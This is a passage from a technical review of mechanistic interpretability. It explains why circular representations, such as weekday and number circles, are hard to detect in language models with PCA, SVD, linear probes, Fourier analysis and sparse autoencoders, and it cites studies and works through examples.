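The network performs these rotations, but engineers built them in. Training determines only how much each head uses each plane and at what angle. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that the largest query and key values tend to lie in slow planes, which never complete a full turn within the longest text the model accepts. In Phi-1, which has 16 planes per head and a limit of 2,048 tokens, plane 12 stood out in many heads. The fastest plane turns by one radian per token, and the heads that used it most had an angle of about one radian between query and key, which favours the previous token.

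RoPE also limits how far one can change a head's coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) derives that one can only rotate and rescale queries and keys within each plane. A 128-dimensional head therefore has 64 fixed planes in which to look directly for circular structure. The vectors that the head copies between tokens have no such planes. The residual stream has none either, because each head applies its own learned matrices to it.

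The stream nevertheless shows signs of special axes. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which shows how often extreme values occur. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far higher in their model. After they applied a random rotation to the activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They still suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

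Later experiments support that suspicion. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with different algorithms. They measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both scale each weight's update separately, and about 3 with plain gradient descent, which does not. The model trained by gradient descent also predicted text worst, so its low kurtosis might have reflected poor training. The researchers therefore built a version of Adam that scales updates in randomly rotated coordinates, and it removed the outliers without reducing performance.

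These outlier channels are unlikely to help in finding a weekday circle. Kaul and colleagues found that the same channels stand out whatever the input, and suspect that they are a by-product of the training algorithm and represent no meaningful feature.

### When principal components find a circle

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not depend on the original axes. Rotating all the activations rotates the principal components with them, so a plot of the activations along those components looks the same, apart from possible reflections. PCA can therefore find a circle spread over thousands of coordinates if the circle accounts for much of the variance.

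GPT-2 meets this condition unusually well. It learns a vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector of the token there, rather than using RoPE. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia applied PCA to these position vectors in the smallest GPT-2 model. Three of the 768 dimensions held about 90 per cent of the variance, and in those three the positions formed a helix. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined had a clear helix, and the exception was OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL. Others had already noticed that many single coordinates of these vectors looked like sine waves, as expected of a helix viewed one axis at a time.

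The vectors contain only position, so no other feature could outrank the helix. Activations inside a working model mix more features. Evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r have a variance of r²/2 along each axis of its plane, so any unrelated direction with more variance ranks above the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock time outranked the weekday circle for this reason.

Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Guda compared the leading principal components of language models with the direction that raises the score of the token the model predicts. The two were 84 to 87 degrees apart on average, so the leading components contained very little of that direction. This is not very surprising, because almost any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a handful of others. A circle can fall outside the leading components for the same reason.

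PCA has a further problem when two circles have the same radius. With a single circle, equal variance along its two axes is harmless, because any two perpendicular axes in the plane show the same circle, only rotated. With two equal circles, the variance is equal along four axes, and any four perpendicular axes in the four-dimensional space are an equally good answer.

Suppose a network represents the weekdays on two circles, with frequencies 1 and 2 and equal radii. PCA may return one axis halfway between the circles' cosine axes and another halfway between their sine axes. The table shows where the days would fall when plotted on these two PCA axes.

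| Day | Distance from centre (in radii) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.41 | 0° |
| Tuesday | 1.27 | 77° |
| Wednesday | 0.88 | 154° |
| Thursday | 0.31 | 231° |
| Friday | 0.31 | 129° |
| Saturday | 0.88 | 206° |
| Sunday | 1.27 | 283° |

The points no longer lie on a circle, and their order by angle is Monday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday. In real data the variances are never exactly equal, but when they are close, sampling noise determines which mixture PCA returns.

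The mixing loses no information. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* about linear autoencoders, which compress activations to a few numbers and then reconstruct them. An optimal linear autoencoder keeps the same subspace as PCA, and rotating the axes within that subspace leaves the reconstruction unchanged. After the rotation, a linear probe that uses all the numbers can predict just as well, but a probe limited to one or two of them may fail. In the weekday example, the four leading components still contain both circles, but PCA can't separate them. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by using a Fourier transform, which separates circles by frequency, whatever their radii.

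### Looking for a rotation in the weights

An investigator could also look for a rotation in the weights, since rotation by a fixed angle is a linear map. The matrix below rotates one plane by 30 degrees and a second by 90 degrees.

```
 0.87  −0.50   0      0
 0.50   0.87   0      0
 0      0      0     −1
 0      0      1      0
```

Here is the same map in an arbitrarily chosen set of perpendicular axes:

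```
 0.52   0.12   0.81   0.24
−0.74   0.52   0.42  −0.10
−0.40  −0.51   0.10   0.76
 0.17   0.68  −0.39   0.60
```

The zeros have gone, and no entry suggests an angle of 30 or 90 degrees.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to analyse a weight matrix, doesn't reveal either plane of the rotation. It finds the perpendicular input directions that a matrix stretches most and least, and the singular values measure how much it stretches them. A rotation doesn't stretch any direction, so all four singular values are 1 and every set of perpendicular input directions fits equally well.

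We can still find the angles from the eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. A turn by an angle θ strictly between 0 and 180 degrees has no real eigenvectors in its plane, but it has two complex ones, with eigenvalues cos θ + i sin θ and cos θ − i sin θ. Both matrices above have the eigenvalues 0.87 ± 0.50i and ±i, which correspond to 30 and 90 degrees. The real and imaginary parts of each eigenvector span the corresponding plane of rotation. The planes would be ambiguous again only if both turned by the same angle, because the eigenvalues would then repeat.

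This method is much less useful in trained networks, where few weight matrices are pure rotations. For example, if the 30-degree turn were followed by a stretch that doubled one axis of its plane and halved the other, both eigenvalues would be real (about 1.50 and 0.67) and would no longer reveal the rotation.

A matrix also has eigenvalues only if its input and output share one space, and many weight matrices connect different spaces. The MLP in Nanda and colleagues' network took 128 numbers as input and produced 512, and a matrix of that shape has no eigenvalues. Even within the residual stream, a layer could read a circle from one plane and write the rotated circle to a perpendicular plane. The combined map would then have only zero eigenvalues, whatever the angle of rotation. SVD would find both planes but not the angle, which depends on where each circle has its zero point. In modular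 addition, the angle also depends on the input, so no fixed matrix contains the rotation.

SVD does identify features when a map responds to them with different strengths. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model whose attention head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, with a different strength for each pair. The head's singular vectors lined up with the features, and the singular values followed the strengths. They also found indirect signs of this alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models. But if a head responds equally to both axes of a circle, SVD can identify the plane at best, and it would mix together several circles of equal strength, as in the 4-by-4 example.

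### Matching separately trained models

If no coordinate of the stream is special, two models trained from different random starting points should arrange the same features along different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. Each copy has 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional stream.

McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one model's stream and applied them to the others. The score was the share of variance they reconstructed, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the places tested in the network and were negative in all the later layers. McCann then ran the same text through the two models being compared and fitted the orthogonal matrix that brought one set of activations closest to the other. This single correction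 raised scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. Results were similar for five two-layer transformers trained separately on a bracket-matching task, where scores were negative before the correction and at least 0.965 after it.

The fitted matrices also looked like random rotations. By a common measure, the expected distance between a random rotation in 512 dimensions and the identity matrix is 32.00. The fitted matrices averaged 31.99, and their eigenvalues were distributed like those of random rotations.

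The evidence for a shared set of features is weaker than these scores suggest. In another set of bracket-matching models, random noise with the right averages and correlations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score doesn't require individual features to match. McCann also measured whether each atom responded to the same tokens in both Pythia models. The average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, well short of a full match.

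Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Even without the correction, at least 99 per cent of the atoms in the middle layers had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with an atom in the other model's dictionary (1 means the same direction). After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand atoms should have a similarity of only about 0.2.

McCann could not align the weights of the bracket-matching models, even after a search that included rotations of the stream. In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that the correction works in models with more than ten billion parameters and that it lets steering directions transfer between models, but neither prediction has been tested. The experiments did not examine circular features, but if the account is right, an investigator who finds the weekday plane in one model would have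 to fit a rotation before looking for it in a separately trained one.

Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly kept its coordinates, which makes them easier to compare. Between separately trained Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, Sweeney could reliably match only a small fraction of coordinates.

### What is harder about circles

A change of coordinates hides straight features as thoroughly as circular ones. The direction for "this text is in French" is also spread over thousands of coordinates, so the freedom to rotate the stream doesn't by itself explain why circles are harder to find. The size of the search doesn't explain it either. In 4,096 dimensions, specifying a plane takes 8,188 numbers, only about twice the 4,095 needed to specify a direction.

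It matters more whether the data distinguish the right axis from the others. Any given straight feature is absent from most text, so measurements along its direction are mostly near zero, with a few large values. Mixing in a second feature blurs this pattern, so a search can use it to pick out the true direction even when PCA has a tie. A circle with evenly spread points looks the same along every axis in its plane, so no such pattern marks one axis as the right one. A method that returns one direction at a time can therefore return any direction in the plane, and the investigator has to recognise that two of them belong together.

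A single direction is also hard to interpret on its own. Along the axis u in the first weekday table, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday are both at −0.22. A researcher who found exactly this direction would see a quantity that falls and then rises over the week, and might not recognise it as one of a circle's two coordinates.

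## Why do linear probes miss circles, or report ones that are not there?

A researcher can train a linear probe on activations for which the value of some quantity is known. Training finds the directions that best predict the quantity, so the researcher does not have to search for a plane. The result depends on how the researcher encodes the quantity. A day of the week can be a number from 0 to 6, a pair of coordinates on a circle, or one of seven labels, and probes trained on these encodings can lead to different conclusions about the same activations.

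### Reading a number from a perfect circle

Take a noiseless circle with coordinates cos(2πkz/p) and sin(2πkz/p), where z runs from 0 to p − 1, and train a probe to output z itself. Over a whole number of turns, the cosine and the sine average zero, have a variance of 1/2 each and are uncorrelated, so their weights can be worked out separately. The best linear prediction of z is

```
(p−1)/2 − cos(2πkz/p) − cot(πk/p) · sin(2πkz/p)
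```

The variance of this prediction is (1 + cot²(πk/p))/2, which equals 1/(2 sin²(πk/p)). The numbers from 0 to p − 1 have a variance of (p² − 1)/12. Dividing the first by the second gives R², the share of the variance that the probe explains:

```
R² = 6 / ( (p² − 1) · sin²(πk/p) )
```

| Circle | Probe for the number | Probe for the sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 values, frequency 1 | 66% | 100% |
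| 7 values, frequency 2 | 20% | 100% |
| 7 values, frequency 3 | 13% | 100% |
| 113 values, frequency 17 | 0.2% | 100% |

For the weekdays at frequency 1, the predictions are as follows.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

The largest errors are on Monday and Sunday, because they are next to each other on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. After rounding, only the predictions for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday are correct.

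A researcher could easily mistake a score of 66 per cent for a noisy straight-line representation. With the same probe at higher frequencies, the network appears hardly to represent the quantity at all. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network adds almost without error, but a probe for the number would explain only about 0.6 per cent of the variance using all five of the network's circles together, if the circles were free of noise.

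A circular probe needs the right frequency as well as the right form. Sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full range, so a probe for the frequency-1 coordinates explains nothing on a frequency-3 circle. A linear probe that predicts the plain number perfectly doesn't rule out circles. The three weekday circles together account for 100% of the variation in the day number, so a linear probe could read that number exactly from a network that held all three.

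### Classifiers succeed on any shape

Many researchers instead train a probe to choose a label. For each day, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, and it picks the day with the highest sum. On the weekday circle, each day's sum can peak on that day, as in the earlier Wednesday example, so the probe gets every day right.

The classifier would be just as accurate if the seven days went round the circle in a scrambled order, or if each had its own perpendicular direction. It would even succeed with the days evenly spaced along a straight line, where the score d·x − d²/2 is highest for the day nearest to position x. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the activations distinguish the days, but not how they are arranged. The classifier's weights reflect some of the geometry, since in the two-dimensional example they can point to the corners of the heptagon, but a researcher who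 reports only accuracy discards this information.

### From approximate numbers to exact ones

Research on number representations in language models shows how much the choice of probe target matters. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the residual stream. R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at any layer were within 1 per cent of the true number.

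The two results are compatible because the numbers cover such a wide range. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, length alone accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in the logarithm. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions fell into bands by length, and they became much more accurate in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small MLP, which did no better. Allowing a curved relationship was evidently not enough while the probe was still predicting the size of the number.

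As a control, they trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that did not appear in the question, and these probes did worse. They also pushed Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction for the answer. At the best layers, the model then gave a larger answer 73 per cent of the time. Since any increase counted as a success, this is evidence that the model uses rough information about size, but it does not show how the model gets exact answers.

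Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the wrong total, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. An error in a noisy measure of size would more often be off by one or two. They therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit. For a digit t in base b, the probe's target is

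```
( cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b) )
```

They converted the two outputs into an angle and the angle into a digit. Trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In base 5 the figures were 67 and 72 per cent, and in most other bases they were below 20 per cent.

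A probe for a single circle representing the whole number, equivalent to base 2000, succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for neighbouring digits in base 10. The probe might therefore have failed for lack of precision, even if the circle exists.

The number helix described earlier, with its circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, is closely related to these digit circles. The last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and the tens digit repeats every 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by applying a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, which gave peaks at 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because it had a large magnitude and suited a base-10 number system. The spectrum was sensitive to how many numbers they used. The peak at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers and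 disappeared with 361.

They also tested whether a straight line would be precise enough for addition. A line fitted to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997. But for sums below 100, adding positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error above 0.5 rounds to the wrong number.

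### Probes built from sine waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of probe on the initial vectors of the tokens 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one such vector per number, so a probe has to be tested on numbers that were absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier can't identify these numbers, because it has no trained weights for their labels.

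Their sinusoidal probe compresses the vector x to 100 numbers with a learned matrix A and scores all 1,000 candidates at once:

```
scores = (B S)ᵀ (A x)
```

Each column of the fixed matrix S lists the values of many sine and cosine waves at one candidate number. B is a second learned matrix. All candidates use the same waves, so what the probe learns from some numbers also applies to the rest. The small modular addition networks scored their candidate answers in a similar way.

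This probe was more accurate than the linear, logarithmic and binary ones and close to perfect in most models. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it misread only four of the 1,000 numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the vectors for those four numbers to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. A linear probe would have to be far more precise, with an R² of about 0.9999992, to round to the right number 95 per cent of the time over this range.

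OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number vectors showed little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model made errors on only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions. The probe's failure shows that it assumed the wrong structure for this model, not that the model represents numbers badly.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to activations inside the models, using ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its probe gives each of its 100 coordinates a single sine wave and learns the wave's frequency, phase and amplitude, so the researcher no longer has to supply the periods. For numbers outside the training set, accuracy was above 80 per cent in nearly all the cases tested and above 90 per cent in most. The weaker results came mainly from the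 first and last layers.

Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Štefánik and colleagues also tested how much of the earlier part of a multi-token number could be recovered from the activation at its last token. Their probe identified the immediately preceding token 99 per cent of the time. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, recovered much less, so relying on it alone would have suggested that the model had lost information it still held.

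Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. The result does contradict the claim that a single direction carries the exact value. However, it is compatible with a broader sense of linearity, in which a feature may have several dimensions, because the sinusoidal probe's scores are weighted sums of the activation and only the choice of the highest score is nonlinear.

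### Fourier spikes without readable digits

Several of these studies looked for peaks in a Fourier spectrum. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a peak at period T doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read a number's remainder modulo T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. They group numbers by this remainder and prove that the total power at period T and its harmonics is proportional to the spread of the groups' average vectors.

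If that power is zero, all the groups have the same average. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat chance, which is slightly too strong. For example, if four even numbers have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero sorts six of the eight correctly. Their conclusion holds for probes that work by separating the averages, which covers most practical cases.

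To prove that power at the right period isn't sufficient, they place each number n on a line at the position

```
e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · floor(n/T)
```

With T = 10, the number 47 lies at 7A + 4B. If B is tiny, the numbers form ten clusters, one for each last digit, and a linear classifier separates them easily. Raising B spreads out each cluster without changing the distances between the clusters' averages, so the power at period 10 stays the same. Once B exceeds 9A, the numbers lie in their usual order, and the last digits repeatedly run from 0 to 9 along the line.

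If numbers lie in order along a line, a linear classifier that predicts their last digit can divide the line into at most ten intervals, each with one label. Every complete run of ten numbers inside an interval contains each last digit once, so the label is right for one number in ten. Incomplete runs at the nine boundaries can add at most nine correct answers. For the numbers 0 to 999, accuracy therefore can't exceed 10.9 per cent.

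Setting A = 1 and B = 10 makes e(n) equal to n, so even a plain number line has power at period 10 that no linear classifier can use. But a plain line has power at every frequency, so nothing stands out at period 10, and we can conclude little about visible spikes from the theorem alone. Fu and colleagues also plot a case with a clear peak and accuracy close to chance, but trained networks provide more convincing examples.

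They trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text, varying the architecture, the training algorithm or the data. They measured how well a linear classifier could predict remainders from the number tokens' vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table gives the scores for the last digit. Muon and AdamW are training algorithms, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent alternatives to the transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that processes text one token at a time.

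| Model and training | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon | 85.4 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Muon | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1 |
| LSTM, AdamW | near 0 |
| word2vec, fixed word vectors | 29.3 |
| Transformer, Muon, numbers isolated from one another | 45.0 |
| Transformer, Muon, numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Transformer, Muon, every number replaced by a random draw | near 0 |

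All of these models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the amount and direction of the variation within each group of its vectors made the groups overlap. Number frequencies alone were enough to produce the spikes, but the digits were readable only when the models could learn which words and other numbers occur near each number.

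The results were different for transformers trained only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens, the classifier recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each output token stood for three digits, so the network had to compute a sum modulo 1000 to produce it. When every number and sum fit into one token, the network did not need to do this, and the classifier's scores stayed near chance.

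In the transformer trained on web text with Muon, the classifier scored only 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5, even though the last digit determines it. A circle of period 10 would produce a low score like this, because digits with the same remainder, such as 2 and 7, lie on opposite sides of it. A linear classifier can't give each such pair its own label using that circle alone. It also needs a component with period 5.

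Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda and colleagues, among others, for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues, because they also removed individual frequencies and measured the effect on the network's predictions.

### Why seven points fit any circle

Probes can also find circles that don't exist. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations for each weekday and trains a circular probe on the seven averages. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, seven points almost always span six dimensions after their mean is subtracted. A linear map with a constant term can then send them to any seven positions, including the corners of a heptagon. The probe can therefore fit the calendar order perfectly, but it can fit the other 359 circular orders, or seven random vectors, just as well.

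Testing the probe on new sentences about the same days doesn't solve the problem. Activations for Monday cluster around their average, so a probe that puts Monday in the wrong place will put new sentences about Monday there too. A probe trained with the days in shuffled order could therefore score almost perfectly on thousands of unseen sentences.

Comparing the calendar order with shuffled orders is informative if the probe uses only a few leading principal components. With m of the six available dimensions, the probe's R² averaged over all possible orders is m/6, which is 33 per cent for two components and 67 per cent for four. A true heptagon in the first two components gives 100 per cent for the calendar order and less for every other order. Using too few components may leave out the circle, but every order fits if the probe uses all six.

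A stronger control against an imposed order is to hold out whole values, for example by training the probe on six days and checking where it places the seventh. Štefánik and colleagues did this with their sinusoidal probe and correctly identified six of the seven weekdays and 11 of the 12 months in every model they tested. The missed day or month was always the first in its list. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, which now came first, so they suspect a flaw in how the probe handles the value zero.

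Kadlčík and colleagues also held out numbers, and their probe scored zero both on random vectors and on the real vectors in shuffled order. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix without the numbers ending in 3. When they projected those numbers into the same space, each fell roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

### Fitting in the other direction

Even success on held-out values doesn't establish that the representation is circular. If a network represents a non-cyclic quantity, such as altitude, along a strongly curved path through many dimensions, a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of it, including a sine and cosine. A circular probe could therefore succeed on new altitudes.

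Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, examine this problem for linear probes in general. In a simulation with two underlying quantities, a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 outputs. They then reversed the fit to measure how much of the variance in the network's activations the two quantities could explain linearly, which they call reverse predictivity. It was about 20 per cent for wide untrained networks and 99 per cent for a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to output the two quantities.

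The two directions also gave different results for DINOv3, a pretrained image model. Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes with people and animals in known positions. A linear probe explained 88 per cent of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the activations. For an untrained copy, the figures were 33 and 2 per cent. Training had added structure related to position, but most of the variance in the activations came from other sources.

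They recommend reporting reverse predictivity alongside probe accuracy, and checking whether the relevant variance lies in the leading components and whether the probe still works under changed conditions. When they trained a probe on scenes in one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

A low reverse predictivity score is hard to interpret when the feature may be circular. On a perfect weekday circle, the day number explains 33 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the sine and cosine of the day's angle explain all of it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives low scores to curved representations, so the result depends on whether the researcher has chosen the right coordinates. Superposition also lowers the score, because a real feature may account for only a small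 share of the activations' variance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit for the number helix also runs from the quantity to the activations, which protects it against an imposed order. Their helix has only nine functions of the number, one of which is zero at every whole number, so for a shuffled order it would explain on average only about 8 per cent of the variance among the activations for 100 numbers. A circular probe could still fit any order of those numbers, even after they reduced the activations to 100 principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, patching it into GPT-J no longer restored the right answer.

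Interventions of this kind test whether the model uses what the probe has found. Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in Llama 3 8B, which should add 5 to that digit and leave the others alone. The model then gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention based on a linear probe for the whole value gave the exact number less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the output, but the low exact rate suggests that the model also holds the number in another form or had already passed on some of that information before the intervention.

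Changing the model's activations can provide evidence for a circle only if the change stays within the circle's plane. Replacing Monday's entire average activation with Wednesday's could change the model's answer even if the seven days were not arranged in a circle.

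## Why do sparse autoencoders break a circle into fragments?

A circular probe requires a researcher to suspect the circle in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help find one without that guess. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. However, each SAE atom is a single direction, which can't represent a circle by itself, so training usually spreads the circle over many atoms. The researcher then has to work out which atoms belong together.

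### What the training objective rewards

An SAE's encoder gives every atom a coefficient, and its decoder adds up the atoms in those proportions. For an activation x, with atoms d₁ to dₙ of length one and learned values W, c and b, the equations are

```
f = ReLU(Wx + c)
x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · S(f)
```

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty S(f), which has weight λ, is either the sum of the coefficients (L1) or the number of nonzero coefficients (L0). TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, each atom can move the reconstruction in only one direction.

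Suppose points are spread evenly round a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in its plane. Four atoms, u, −u, v and −v, reproduce every point exactly. The point at angle t is |cos t| times one atom plus |sin t| times another, so two atoms are active at all but four angles. The coefficients add up to 4/π on average, or about 1.27.

Alternatively, the SAE can place m atoms evenly around the circle and represent each point using only the nearest one. The error is largest at points π/m from the nearest atom, where it is sin(π/m). The table compares the two kinds of code with λ = 0.1.

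| Atoms | Active at once | Worst error | Average sum of coefficients | Average loss with L1 | Average loss with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 along the axes | 2 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.127 | 0.200 |
| Ring of 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Ring of 32 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

The ring of 32 has the lowest loss under both penalties, although only the four-atom code reconstructs the circle exactly. The ring of 8 has a lower loss than the four-atom code only when the penalty counts active atoms. An L1 penalty also allows a compromise, because two neighbours in a ring of 8 can in principle reproduce any point between them exactly, with coefficients that sum to about 1.05 on average. A TopK SAE has to divide its k active atoms among all the features present, so using one atom for the circle instead of two frees one for another feature.

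Small experiments show the same tendency. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two atoms on a circle, both atoms were active everywhere, and the offset b allowed the reconstruction to reach the negative side. With ten atoms, the atoms spread around the circle and only some were active at each point. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes SAEs trained with 4, 8 and 24 atoms. Finer tiling reduced the total loss slightly, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of atoms.

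The incentive is even stronger for weekdays, because they occupy only seven points. Seven atoms can reproduce those points exactly, with one atom active at a time. If Gupta and colleagues are right that weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B are seven separate states, one atom per day is a reasonable description of them, but it leaves out the calendar order, which shows only in the angles between the atoms.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

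*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. One is capture, where a single group of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, reproduces every point to within a chosen error. A circle spans two dimensions, but an SAE without the offset b needs at least three atoms to capture it because coefficients can't be negative.

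The other two are forms of tiling. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the shape, and one switches off as the next switches on. In dilution, several atoms are active on each stretch, these sets of atoms overlap heavily, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Their main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a shape spans k dimensions, k of the atoms span the same subspace, and the SAE reconstructs the shape well. If the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of atoms is below 1/(2k − 1), those k atoms reproduce the shape with an error of the same order as the SAE's own. For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3, so every pair of atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. A ring of seven atoms breaks this condition because its neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart.

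The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a procedure that searches for the best atoms for each input. In practice, a better encoder alone is unlikely to be enough. In experiments on artificial data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that such a search still failed when it used an SAE's learned dictionary, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested capture on artificial activations made from 48 known shapes: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space and summed points from four shapes to make each data point. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each shape, they repeatedly chose the atom whose direction explained the most remaining variance,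 and measured how well the chosen atoms reproduced the shape.

Capture was best with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, redundant atoms diluted each shape. Four is surprisingly low, since four of these shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, more than four atoms can cover. But the atoms formed the clearest groups when about 8 to 16 were active. The experiment shows that the sparsity setting matters, but gives little guidance on choosing it for a language model, where nobody knows how many features are active at once.

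The test on a real model used the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs (standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), each with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, on 500 million tokens of text, and analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They collected activations for nine concepts, including weekdays, years, colours, temperatures and ages, and again chose atoms one at a time.

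The variance explained rose with each added atom and levelled off only once the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions each shape spans. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute these shapes. Their curve averages over concepts and designs, so it doesn't show how many atoms the weekday circle needs.

Individual atoms responded to limited stretches of each shape. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some atoms that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. When the researchers coloured the space around the weekday circle by the most active atom, the space split into regions for separate days.

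### How clustering found the weekday circle

Neighbouring fragments of a circle point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity to reassemble the circles. They ran text through the model and the SAE, then rebuilt the activations from each group's atoms alone, skipping any activation for which none of those atoms fired. They plotted these partial reconstructions along their principal components and looked for a shape. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, with the intensity direction as the first.

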